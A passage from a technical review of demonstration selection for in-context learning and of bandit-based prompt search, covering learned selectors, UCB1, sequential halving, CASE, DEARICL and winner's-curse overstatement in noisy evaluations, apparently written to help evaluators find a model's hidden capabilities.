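But a selector can beat nearest neighbours and still do worse than using no demonstrations. On ages, the zero-shot prompt beats the learned selector with four, eight and sixteen demonstrations. Only a single demonstration helped, and it lowered the error only slightly, to 5.90, so an evaluator who wanted the model's best performance on ages would gain almost nothing from this selector. KADID-10k is the only factual dataset where the selector clearly improves on using no demonstrations.

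The division between fact and taste is also doubtful. The quality scores in KonIQ-10k come from crowd workers, so they are opinions too. KADID-10k contains 81 original images with 125 distorted versions of each, so a picture's nearest neighbours are mostly other versions of the same scene. In one case, the similarity rule retrieved eleven versions of one beach. This redundancy would explain the learned selector's advantage on KADID-10k whether or not the task is factual.

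The KonIQ-10k result may not be stable either. In a second comparison in the supplement, nearest neighbours had slightly lower error than the learned selector with four demonstrations (0.45 against 0.48). The zero-shot error there was 0.78 instead of 0.42. Zero-shot prompts don't use a selector, so something else about the test must have changed.

Lee and colleagues also shuffled the selector's eight demonstrations and concluded that order hardly matters. But shuffling lowered the error from 7.05 to 6.51 on ages and from 0.67 to 0.53 on attractiveness. The improvement on ages is about as large as the selector's lead over nearest neighbours with eight demonstrations. Either order matters a good deal for this model, or the noise is as large as the effect of learning the selector.

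### Using the selector with another model

Selectors would require much less training if one trained on a single model also worked with others. Lee and colleagues trained separate selectors on three models and tested each selector with four models, again on ages with four demonstrations.

| Selector | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Phi-3.5-vision | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 7.27 | 6.54 | 5.96 | 7.38 |
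| Trained on Gemma | 6.27 | 5.58 | 6.05 | 10.62 |
| Trained on Qwen | 6.81 | 5.95 | 6.17 | 9.69 |
| Trained on InternVL | 6.01 | 5.77 | 5.06 | 8.87 |

Selectors used with a model other than the one they were trained on beat nearest neighbours in five of nine cases. None did so on InternVL2-8B, but neither did the selector trained on that model, so transfer does not explain the failure there. Lee and colleagues say that selectors usually do best with the model they were trained on. The table gives little support for this, since the best selector for Gemma was trained on InternVL and the best one for Qwen was trained on Gemma.

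Transfer between tasks was less reliable. On KADID-10k, the selector trained on ages worked about as well as one trained for that dataset, with errors of 0.94 and 0.98 respectively when using four demonstrations. On attractiveness, its error was 1.03, nearly three times that of nearest neighbours. Lee and colleagues suspect that it retrieved faces of very different ages, which would be distracting for that task.

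### Training the model to find its own demonstrations

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ActICL*, argue that trained selectors generalise poorly to new tasks, and they instead train a vision-language model to search the pool itself, without a separate selector. The model writes a description of the example it wants, looks through short previews, opens a few in full and decides which to keep. It can search again before choosing a final set. Training combines both earlier ideas. The model first learns to imitate its own successful searches, then trains with reinforcement learning that penalises long searches and prompts.

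This method improved average performance by 11.6 percentage points over similarity-based selection across three open-weight models and seven benchmarks. Not all of that gain comes from better selection, because the same model chooses the demonstrations and answers the question, and training changes its weights for both. Li and colleagues report that training also made the model better at using demonstrations it had not chosen.

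In a cleaner test, the researchers gave the chosen demonstrations to GPT-5.6-Sol, a frontier model they did not train. With four demonstrations, it scored an average of 3.5 points higher across three benchmarks than with demonstrations chosen by similarity. This second use is the relevant one for finding hidden capabilities, since an evaluator wants to know what the original model can do without more training.

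### Costs and assumptions

| Method | Runs of the model for training | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | about 360,000, with four sets per query | correct answers, text output |
| Lever-LM | about 1.9 million | correct answers, token probabilities |
| Lee and colleagues | not stated | numerical answers |
| Active Example Selection | about 800,000 per task | labelled examples, label probabilities |
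| RetICL | up to 250,000 | correct answers, token probabilities |

Some runs take longer than others. Lever-LM's search only scores a known answer, which is faster than generating one. When Yang and colleagues instead generated captions and scored them with CIDEr, building the dataset took about ten times as long. Lee and colleagues report about 7 hours on one A100 GPU for 16,000 steps. If each step tries one new demonstration, the total is somewhat more than 16,000 runs, far fewer than for any other method in the table.

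After training, most of these selectors add almost no time to a query. Lever-LM takes 0.328 seconds to choose demonstrations, compared with 0.317 for image similarity. ActICL is the exception, because a large model reasons through several steps for each query.

Training a selector is therefore easiest to justify when it will serve many queries. For a single task, Zhang and colleagues also tried drawing ten random sets of four demonstrations, testing each on 100 labelled examples and keeping the best. This took 1,000 predictions instead of 800,000 and scored 72.5%, slightly above the 71.4% of their trained selector.

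## Exploration and exploitation in bandit theory

Zhang and colleagues' random search on text classification divided 1,000 trials equally among ten demonstration sets. Twenty trials were probably enough to show that some of these sets were poor, and their other eighty would have been more useful for comparing the best sets. Bandit theory studies how to divide a limited number of trials among options of unknown quality, and it offers better ways than equal division to choose from a short list of prompts. Its guarantees do not cover the method of Chen and colleagues, although their title uses the theory's phrase "exploration and exploitation".

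### Slot machines and regret

"One-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces $K$ machines, called arms, with unknown average payouts and repeatedly chooses which one to pull. In prompt search, an arm is a prompt or a demonstration set, and a pull runs the model on one randomly drawn labelled question. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward $\mu_i$ of arm $i$ is the prompt's accuracy.

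Pulling the arm that has done best so far is exploitation. Pulling another arm to learn more about it is exploration. Regret measures what the gambler loses by not knowing the best arm from the start:

$$R_n = n\mu^{*} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mu_{I_t}\Big],$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the best arm's average and $I_t$ is the arm pulled at step $t$. With two prompts that answer 70% and 60% of questions correctly, alternating between them for 1,000 questions gives a regret of 50, or fifty fewer correct answers than the better prompt would have produced on average.

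Pure exploitation can do much worse. Suppose the gambler tries each prompt once and then always uses the one with the higher average. With probability $0.3 \times 0.6 = 18\%$, the better prompt fails its only trial and the worse one succeeds. The better prompt then has an average of 0, and the other's average can never fall to 0, so the gambler never tries the better prompt again.

### How UCB1 avoids getting stuck

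Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple rule that escapes this trap. UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") pulls every arm once, and then always pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar{X}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_i}}.$$

Here $\bar{X}_i$ is the arm's average reward so far, $T_i$ is the number of times the gambler has pulled it, and $t$ is the total number of pulls. The second term is a bonus that is larger for arms with fewer pulls. After 100 pulls, a prompt with 63 correct answers out of 90 has an index of $0.70 + 0.32 = 1.02$. A prompt with 6 out of 10 has an index of $0.60 + 0.96 = 1.56$, so UCB1 tries the second prompt next.

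The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average of $T$ pulls falls short of the true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is the bonus, this probability is $t^{-4}$, so an arm's index is almost always at least as high as its true mean. Now take an arm whose mean is $\Delta$ below the best. As long as the averages stay within their margins, its index can exceed the best arm's only while twice its bonus is at least $\Delta$, which means

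$$T_i \le \frac{8 \ln t}{\Delta^2}.$$

Each of these pulls adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so a weaker arm adds about $8 \ln n / \Delta$ in total. Lai and Robbins had shown that logarithmic growth is the best possible. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* proves that simple rules achieve logarithmic growth at every point in time, not only in the long run, for any rewards with a limited range.

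The guarantee is weak for prompt searches of typical size. *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of lecture slides by Cesa-Bianchi, bounds the regret at $(8K/\Delta)\ln n + 5K$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. For the two prompts above, always using the worse one would lose 0.1 per question, and the bound falls below that total loss only after about 15,600 questions. UCB1 usually does much better than its bound, but this isn't guaranteed.

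### Finding the best arm

Regret counts every wrong answer during the trials. This is the right measure when the trials are real work, such as when a company tests prompts on customers' questions and each bad answer does some harm. An evaluator searching for a hidden capability doesn't care how many test questions the model gets wrong during the search, as long as the final prompt is good.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) make this argument for prompt search in general in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*. Best-arm identification, also known as pure exploration, is the problem of finding the best arm within a fixed number of trials, regardless of the rewards earned during them. A related version fixes an acceptable chance of error and minimises the number of trials. Stephens (2022) analyses algorithms for both.

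A rule that keeps regret low, such as UCB1, is inefficient for telling which of two prompts is better. Both prompts need trials, but if their mean scores differ by $\Delta$, UCB1 gives the apparent loser only about $\ln n/\Delta^2$ of the $n$ trials, up to a constant. The chance that an average over $T$ trials is off by $\Delta$ falls roughly like $e^{-cT\Delta^2}$ for some constant $c$. The chance of error therefore falls like a power of $n$ under UCB1, but exponentially in $n$ if the two prompts share the trials equally.

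The number of trials needed to tell two prompts apart is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between their accuracies. If both accuracies are near 50%, the difference between the measured scores has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$ after $n$ trials per prompt. A true gap of $\Delta$ is twice this error when $n = 2/\Delta^2$, which is 200 trials per prompt for a gap of ten points, 800 for five and 20,000 for one. Testing both prompts on the same questions usually reduces these numbers. But if the model always returns its most likely answer, repeating a question gives no new information, so each prompt can have at most 9,009 useful trials, one for each OK-VQA training question.

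### Sequential halving

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced an algorithm for a fixed budget that needs no tuning. Sequential halving works like a knockout tournament:

1. Divide the budget $T$ equally among $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds, where $n$ is the number of arms.
2. In each round, divide that round's trials equally among the surviving arms.
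3. Drop the half with the lower averages, and repeat until one arm remains.

With 64 prompts and 6,144 trials, there are six rounds of 1,024 trials.

| Round | Prompts left | New trials for each | Total for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 16 | 64 | 112 |
| 4 | 8 | 128 | 240 |
| 5 | 4 | 256 | 496 |
| 6 | 2 | 512 | 1,008 |

Equal division would give every prompt 96 trials. Sequential halving gives fewer than 96 to each prompt it drops in the first two rounds and more than 960 to each of the two finalists.

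Karnin and colleagues prove that the algorithm picks a wrong arm with probability at most

$$3 \log_2 n \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{T}{8 H_2 \log_2 n}\right), \qquad H_2 = \max_{i \ge 2} \frac{i}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best arm and the $i$-th best. Since the gaps enter squared, halving all of them makes the problem four times as expensive. Prompts that are clearly bad add little. If one prompt is 10 points better than the other 63, $H_2$ is 6,400, and bringing the bound down to 5% takes 1.8 million trials. Suppose instead that one rival is 5 points behind, six are 10 points behind and the other 56 are 30 points behind. Then $H_2$ is 800, and 226,000 trials are enough, although the closest rival is now closer.

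Both figures are far above 6,144. With that budget, the formula gives a "probability" above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The algorithm does much better than this suggests. If the best prompt has an accuracy of 70% and all the others 60%, a normal approximation gives sequential halving about a two-thirds chance of finding the best prompt, compared with a little under 40% for equal division. More than half of sequential halving's failures happen in the first round, when it keeps or drops each prompt based on 16 trials.

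### Bandits inside a prompt optimiser

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of these ideas to prompts. Its method, ProTeGi, improves written instructions. A language model reads some of the mistakes made with the current prompt, describes what might be wrong with the prompt, and rewrites it. A beam search keeps the four best prompts at each step. These can produce 32 new versions, so a bandit algorithm selects the next four.

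Pryzant and colleagues expected best-arm algorithms to work better than UCB, because minimising regret is the wrong goal here. They compared five selection rules with GPT-3.5 on two text classification tasks: detecting attempts to make a chatbot break its rules, and detecting false political statements. UCB-E is a variant of UCB that explores more, and successive rejects drops one prompt per round instead of half of them. Scores are F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

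| Selection rule | Rule-breaking, 25 trials per prompt | Rule-breaking, 50 | False statements, 25 | False statements, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| UCB | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| UCB-E | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Successive rejects | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Sequential halving | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Every bandit algorithm beat dividing the budget equally, but the two UCB rules did at least as well as the best-arm algorithms in nearly every comparison. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that UCB may balance exploration and exploitation better in practice. The differences may also be noise. Sequential halving scored lower on both tasks when its budget doubled, although more trials should not lower its score. Each score is an average of three runs with 150 test examples, and an accuracy near 80% in a single run has a standard error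 of about 3.3 points.

### Choosing prompts on a small budget

Shi and colleagues later found the opposite with their framework, TRIPLE. For each task, they generated 30 instructions and allowed 150 model calls, an average of five per instruction. They tested sequential halving and continuous rejection, which can drop an instruction after any trial instead of waiting for the end of a round. On twelve text tasks with GPT-3.5, sequential halving scored 15% higher than equal division and 5% higher than UCB, while continuous rejection scored 12% and 3% higher. These gains are relative, so a 15% gain would raise 60% accuracy to 69%. Results with Llama 2 were similar. Shi and colleagues chose the twelve tasks from 47 because they were neither too easy nor too hard, and the choice of instruction matters most on such tasks.

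At this budget, sequential halving first tests each prompt on a single question and then drops half of them. This is risky, but equal division judges each prompt on only five answers, so many prompts will tie. UCB1 gives too many trials to weak prompts. After all 150 trials, its exploration bonus for a prompt tested five times is 1.42, which is larger than the whole range of possible scores. A prompt with 30% accuracy would still get about three trials for every seven given to a prompt with 90% accuracy.

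Budget size probably explains much of the disagreement with ProTeGi. When Shi and colleagues raised the budget to ten calls per prompt, continuous rejection led equal division by 9.7%, and at thirty calls all methods performed about equally. Pryzant and colleagues had used 25 and 50. Shi and colleagues also put their own algorithms into ProTeGi, again with five calls per prompt. The average score over the twelve tasks rose from 64% with UCB to 69% with continuous rejection.

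It rose further, to 73%, with a version that shares information between prompts. The earlier algorithms treat every arm as unrelated, although two instructions that differ in one word will probably perform alike. This version turns each prompt into an embedding, trains a function to predict scores from embeddings, and drops the half with the lowest predictions. Another version groups similar prompts, finds the best group, and searches inside it. Both can handle more prompts than trials. With 150 prompts and 100 calls to GPT-3.5, they scored 28% and 21% higher, respectively, than Bayesian optimisation, an established search method that also uses embeddings. The published pseudocode for the first version, as written, can't have produced these results, because its first round alone would make 150 calls.

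TRIPLE can also choose demonstrations. Shi and colleagues used it to pick four from 50 candidates with 100 calls, and tested two selection rules. One takes the four examples that work best individually. The other divides the candidates into four groups of similar examples and takes the best from each. Average accuracy on the twelve tasks was about 66% with random examples, 72% when the calls were divided equally among the candidates, 72% with the grouping rule and 75% with the four best individual examples. Both rules test one demonstration at a time, which keeps the number of arms at 50 but can't reveal when two examples work well only together.

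### Whole demonstration sets as arms

Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, made each complete set an arm. Their algorithm, CASE, divides the training examples into five clusters and forms sets with one example from each. If every cluster had 100 examples, there would be ten billion sets, far too many to try each one even once. CASE therefore assumes a simple formula for a set's accuracy:

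$$\rho(E) = \sum_{i \in E} \alpha_i\, \bar{c}_i.$$

Here $\bar{c}_i$ is the average similarity between example $i$ and a group of validation questions, and $\alpha_i$ is an unknown weight. The imaginary case above has only 500 weights to learn. Testing one set gives evidence about all five of its members, and so about every other set that includes any of them.

The algorithm looks for the ten best sets. It keeps its current top ten and a shortlist of five challengers, which it refreshes each round from randomly drawn sets. For a challenger $s$ and a current favourite $b$, it computes

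$$B(s, b) = \hat{\rho}(s) - \hat{\rho}(b) + W(s, b),$$

where $\hat{\rho}$ is the formula's current estimate and $W$ is the uncertainty in the difference. This is the most by which the challenger could plausibly be better. CASE finds the pair for which this value is highest, tests the set that would most reduce the uncertainty about them on 20 validation questions, and refits the weights. It stops when no challenger could plausibly be more than 10 points better.

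On GSM8K, CASE needed 480 model calls, compared with 3,619 for EXPLORA, an earlier method. On TabMWP, it needed 1,420, compared with EXPLORA's 9,986. On AquaRAT, another mathematics benchmark, it needed slightly more than EXPLORA, which always stops after ten rounds. Purohit and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 the example sets that CASE found for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Accuracy on GSM8K was 79.9%, compared with 77.9% for EXPLORA and 67.8% for random examples. Testing each set once and keeping the best gave 76.7%.

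CASE tests whole sets of demonstrations, but the formula it uses to rank them adds up a fixed contribution from each example, whatever else is in the set. This matters for hidden capabilities because the ranking ignores interactions between demonstrations. If the five-legged dog helps only when the two-legged parrot is also in the set, the effect will appear in the trials, but the fitted weights will average it out.

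CASE also guarantees a limit on the number of trials before it stops, and this limit again depends on squared gaps. The guarantee covers only sets that reached the top ten or the shortlist, so the best set overall may never have been tested. Purohit and colleagues assume the sets on these lists are close to the best available and leave a proof for later work.

### A network in place of the formula

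*Data Efficient Sample Selection for In-Context Learning* (V, Levi and Anand, 2026) replaces the sum with a small neural network. Its method, DEARICL, gives the network the embedding of a question and the average embedding of the examples in a set, and the network predicts how well the set will work for that question. The predictions no longer have to be sums, so the network can represent some interactions between examples. It can't represent all of them, because the average doesn't depend on the order of the examples, and different sets can have the same average.

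The bandit search resembles CASE in keeping a top ten and a shortlist of challengers. The algorithm estimates uncertainty by running the network many times with random parts switched off (dropout) and measuring how much the predictions vary. After the search, the network can rank the shortlisted sets for each new question without further calls to the language model.

V and colleagues tested DEARICL with Llama 3.2 3B on two mathematics benchmarks and one translation benchmark. The translation score, BERTScore, measures how similar the output is to a reference text.

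| Method | GSM8K | AquaRAT | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar examples | 61.1 | 41.3 | 68.4 |
| CASE, one choice for all questions | 67.0 | 46.1 | 65.4 |
| CASE, run again for each question | 70.0 | 47.5 | 71.7 |
| DEARICL, one choice for all questions | 69.9 | 50.0 | 68.8 |
| DEARICL, one choice per question | 75.7 | 55.1 | 78.9 |
| The same, with random exploration | 69.1 | 49.2 | 70.4 |

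The reported gains of 8 to 16% over running CASE for each question amount to 5.7 to 7.6 points. Choosing a set for each question added 5 to 10 points over the best fixed choice, which supports searching for a rule instead of a single set. The result most useful for bandit theory is in the last row, where replacing guided exploration with random exploration lost 6 to 8.5 points. Most or all of the advantage over CASE therefore came from deciding carefully which sets to test.

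DEARICL used 2,600 model calls on GSM8K, 1,580 on AquaRAT and 48 on translation. For CASE, V and colleagues report 10,200, 4,360 and 87 calls on the same tasks. Purohit and colleagues had reported 480 calls on GSM8K. V and colleagues' figure for CASE is 21 times that number, and DEARICL's is more than five times. Both groups searched for ten sets, kept five challengers and used the same stopping threshold, but they used different language models, and DEARICL's search scored answers by text similarity instead of accuracy. An algorithm that runs until it reaches a set confidence level can take much longer when the rewards change, so the savings in either paper may not carry over to another task.

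DEARICL's theoretical guarantee is also harder to interpret. The bound on its estimation error shrinks with more dropout runs, but those runs produce no new answers from the language model. The bound also includes terms for the network's bias and for instability in its training. If these terms are large, the guarantee is weak, and the size of the bias can't be read directly from the language model's answers.

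| Method | What an arm is | Sharing between arms | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProTeGi | an instruction | none | text classification |
| TRIPLE | an instruction or one demonstration | none, or through embeddings | varied text tasks |
| CASE | a set of five demonstrations | a sum over examples | mathematics, finance and common-sense questions |
| DEARICL | a set of demonstrations | a neural network | mathematics and translation |

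All four were tested only on text. The mathematics also applies to images, since a bandit algorithm uses only rewards. But the gaps in expected reward between demonstration sets, which determine how many trials the search needs, could be larger or smaller for a vision-language model.

### Choosing a set for each query

The trained selector of Chen and colleagues chooses demonstrations for each query, so its task is a contextual bandit, in which the learner receives some information before each choice and the best arm depends on that information. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, note that regret is then measured against the best policy instead of the best fixed arm. The selector's actions are also combinatorial, because each one is an ordered set of demonstrations. Shi and colleagues suggest contextual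 bandits for future work on prompts that depend on the input.

In choosing among 64 fixed prompts, the main difficulty was noise, because each trial used a different question. For a single query, a model that always returns its most likely answer gives the same result every time it sees the same prompt, so each pair of demonstrations needs only one trial. The difficulty here is that there are 81 million pairs. The selector must also handle new queries, so what it learns from one query has to carry over to others.

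A large number of arms doesn't by itself make the search hard. If 1% of the pairs work for a query, 299 independent random draws have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the pool is. If all 299 fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the pairs work for that query. But 1% of the OK-VQA pairs is more than 800,000, so there could still be a great many successful prompts.

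### Exploration in the trained selector

The stochastic beam search of Chen and colleagues explores by drawing sets at random. How much it explores depends on the selector's probabilities and on the temperature and beam width, which are fixed. It does not track how often it has tried a pair or how certain its estimate of that pair's value is.

Suppose the selector gives two pairs the same low probability for a query, but one has failed on fifty similar queries and the other has never been tried. UCB1 would give the untested pair a large bonus, and CASE would give it a wide margin of uncertainty. The beam search is equally likely to draw either pair, because a low probability can mean that a pair has failed or only that the network currently gives other pairs higher probabilities.

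Training makes this worse because the policy gradient raises the probability of sets that worked and lowers the probability of the others, whether or not the search has tested them. If a set's probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, its chance of appearing in four independent draws falls from about 4% to 0.4%. UCB1 does the opposite, raising an arm's bonus while it pulls other arms. The entropy bonus that Scarlatos and Lan used in RetICL would slow the narrowing, but it spreads probability over all candidates rather than favouring those with little evidence.

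The proofs for the bandit algorithms therefore don't apply. The UCB1 proof assumes that every arm is pulled at least once at the start, and the sequential halving proof assumes that all surviving arms get equal trials. The selector evaluates at most 90 of the 81 million pairs for each training query. Chen and colleagues give no bound on its regret or on its chance of missing the best set, and the method as published provides no basis for one.

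The search can still work well without this guarantee. On OK-VQA, the selector beat random demonstrations by 3.6 points, and because all queries share its weights, a success on one can guide the search on thousands of others. UCB1 with a separate arm for each pair would use up its trials before repeating any arm. The missing guarantee matters more when the search finds nothing. An evaluator can put an upper bound on the share of successful pairs after 299 random draws fail, but not after 299 draws from a trained selector fail, because the selector may have concentrated its draws on the wrong part of the pool.

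### What a guarantee would need

A useful guarantee has to assume some structure, so that testing a few sets gives information about the rest. The usual assumption is that the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features of the query and the set. Purohit and colleagues cite a regret bound of order $d\sqrt{n \log n}$ for a related algorithm in a linear setting, where $n$ is the number of trials. Ignoring the constant factor, this gives an average regret of about $0.006\,d$ per trial over the 360,000 trials that Chen and colleagues would need at four sets per query. Keeping the average below 10 percentage points would require fewer than 17 features, but a formula like CASE's, with one weight for each OK-VQA training example, has 9,009.

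Interactions between examples make the problem harder. Giving every pair its own weight would add 40 million unknowns, one for each unordered pair that could be tested, so it would not reduce the testing needed. The algorithm would have to predict interactions from a few properties, such as how much the answers in the set differ or how similar the images are. Nobody has shown that a few such properties predict which demonstrations help a vision-language model. The algorithm would also need an accurate measure of its uncertainty, a way to find the most promising set without scoring all of them, and new queries that resemble the training queries.

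An evaluator can get part of the benefit without any of this by running sequential halving on the 64 pairs that the trained selector chooses most often, with a different random training question for each trial. The 6,144 trials would add less than 2% to the 360,000 already used for training. The winning pair would also provide the missing baseline, in which every query gets the same good pair. Its score should come from questions that weren't used in the sequential halving, because the best of 64 noisy results tends to be too high.

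## Noisy rewards and prompts that win by luck

Suppose 64 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and an evaluator tests each one on 100 separate queries. On average, the highest-scoring prompt will score 71 to 72%, although it is no better than the other 63. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Random error in the scores is enough to cause it, even if there is no flaw that a search could exploit.

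### Where the noise comes from

The largest source of noise in the reward is often a shortage of test queries. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem*, Taneja (2025) used beam search to rewrite instructions for GPT-4o and scored each version on five development examples, so a single answer was worth 20 points. On a reasoning task, the development score rose from 0.40 to 0.80, while the score on ten test examples rose from 0.20 to 0.50. Taneja attributes the smaller test gain to overfitting, but the two gains differ by only 10 points, or half a development example, which is weak evidence of overfitting. Luck could also explain much of the development gain. The search tried twelve new prompts, and if all twelve had a true accuracy of 40% and independent results, at least one would reach 0.80 about two-thirds of the time.

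Random decoding adds more noise. Many systems sample their answers, so the same prompt can succeed on a query one time and fail the next. Shi and colleagues therefore define a prompt's performance as an average over both the queries and the sampled answers.

A judge, a model that scores another model's answers, can also give different verdicts between runs. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes automated prompt optimisation on suites of 9 to 100 test cases, many of them scored by a judge. Rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case. One case is 1 percentage point in the largest suite but 11 in the smallest. Reruns also can't show whether the suite happens to contain unusually easy cases.

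Reference answers may also be wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372.

Even with a good reference, exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. One example is an answer of 12/36 where the reference is 1/3. The share of correct answers that the checker rejected also depends on how many it accepted. If it accepted half of all answers, all of them correct, it would have rejected about 28% of the correct ones.

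### How much the best score overstates

With an accuracy of $p$ and $n$ independent queries, a score has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 4.9 points for 60% and 100 queries. Let $\kappa_K$ be the average of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If all $K$ prompts are equally good, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx p + \kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

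For 64 prompts, $\kappa_K$ is about 2.34, so the best score averages $60 + 2.34 \times 4.9 = 71.5\%$. The table shows how many percentage points too high the best score is, on average, in other cases with a true accuracy of 60%.

| Prompts | 100 queries each | 400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

The same thing happens when a model guesses at random. On 100 questions with four options each, the best of 64 prompts would score about 35% on average instead of 25%, which an evaluator could mistake for a weak hidden capability.

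Most searches test every prompt on the same queries. An easy batch then raises all the scores together, and only the differences between prompts help one of them win. If any two prompts disagree on a share $q$ of the queries, with one right and the other wrong, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx p + \kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}.$$

With $q = 20\%$, the best of the 64 prompts averages about 67%. But the shared luck remains, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points in this example, and it can make the whole search look better or worse than it is.

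Real prompts also differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the overstatement for this case. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$ and the noise specific to each prompt has a standard deviation of $e$, it is

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\; \kappa_K.$$

Suppose $s$ is 5 points in the example with separate queries. The winning prompt then scores about 76% on average, while its true accuracy is about 68%. Picking it was still worthwhile, although half of its apparent lead is due to luck.

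### Prompt searches that report too much progress

Hu and Tang also measured the effect. In their main experiments, Qwen language models wrote four new versions of their own instruction at each step, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version. The program scored every version on the same small set of queries, and Hu and Tang measured true progress on 600 other queries. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC) and messages from bank customers (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K).

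In a pre-registered study with eight runs per setting, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the other queries when the search used 16 queries, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. The problem was worse when there was little room for improvement. The next table shows gains in percentage points for searches that started from a good instruction. GEPA is a published prompt optimiser that rewrites instructions after examining failures.

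| Search and task | Reported, 16 queries | Real, 16 queries | Reported, 256 queries | Real, 256 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Simple loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

More queries made the reports more accurate, but didn't always lead to better prompts. In the pre-registered study, going from 16 to 256 queries raised the real gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model, but made no clear difference on GSM8K. GEPA's real gains from a weak starting prompt didn't grow with the number of queries either. With a fixed budget, testing each prompt on more queries leaves fewer prompts to test.

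All of these searches changed written instructions for text tasks. The arithmetic should also apply to demonstration sets and images because it uses only scores, but the size of the effect depends on how often two sets lead to different results.

### Separating 64.7% from 63.3%

When Chen and colleagues removed stochastic beam search, the OK-VQA score fell from 64.7 to 63.3. If we treat each answer as right or wrong and test the two versions on separate queries, a gap of 1.4 points equals two standard errors when

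$$n = \frac{4\,(0.647 \times 0.353 + 0.633 \times 0.367)}{0.014^2} \approx 9{,}400$$

queries per version. OK-VQA has only 5,046 test questions. Even 9,400 would give the measured gap just a 50% chance of exceeding two standard errors, and an 80% chance would take about 18,400.

A paired comparison tests both versions on the same queries. The queries that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so only the disagreements add noise:

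$$n = \frac{4\,(q - 0.014^2)}{0.014^2}.$$

If the versions disagree on 10% of queries, about 2,000 queries are enough. The OK-VQA test set is large enough as long as they disagree on less than a quarter of queries. Hu and Tang found per-query variances of roughly 0.03 to 0.2 when comparing rewrites of an instruction, which would require between 600 and 4,100 queries. The test set is larger than that, but Chen and colleagues would need to report how often the versions disagree to confirm that it is large enough here.

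Tuning the selector on the test questions also inflates its score somewhat, because the winning setting is partly lucky (the winner's curse). If ten settings were equally good and any two disagreed on 15% of the questions, the top scorer would appear about 0.6 points better than it is. That is small compared with the 3.6-point lead over random demonstrations, but a sizeable part of the 1.4 points.

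### False rewards in a group of four

During training, noise also changes what the selector learns. Suppose all four demonstration sets for a query fail, but the scoring rule accepts one wrong answer. The correct rewards (0, 0, 0, 0) would have produced no update, but the incorrect rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) give the set behind that answer an advantage of +4, the largest possible in a group of four. Conversely, if the only successful set in a group is wrongly given a reward of 0, the selector learns nothing from that query.

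Over many groups, some of this damage averages out. Let $\rho_0$ be the probability that the rule accepts a wrong answer and $\rho_1$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If these rates are the same for every demonstration set, a set with a true success rate of $\mu$ has an average observed reward of

$$\rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,\mu.$$

Cai and colleagues derive this relation for single answers. As long as $\rho_0 + \rho_1$ is below 1, better sets still receive higher rewards on average. Flips that are equally common in both directions therefore mainly weaken the signal. At a flip rate of 10%, the gap in average reward between two sets shrinks by a fifth, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many trials as it would without flips. At 25%, it takes about four times as many.

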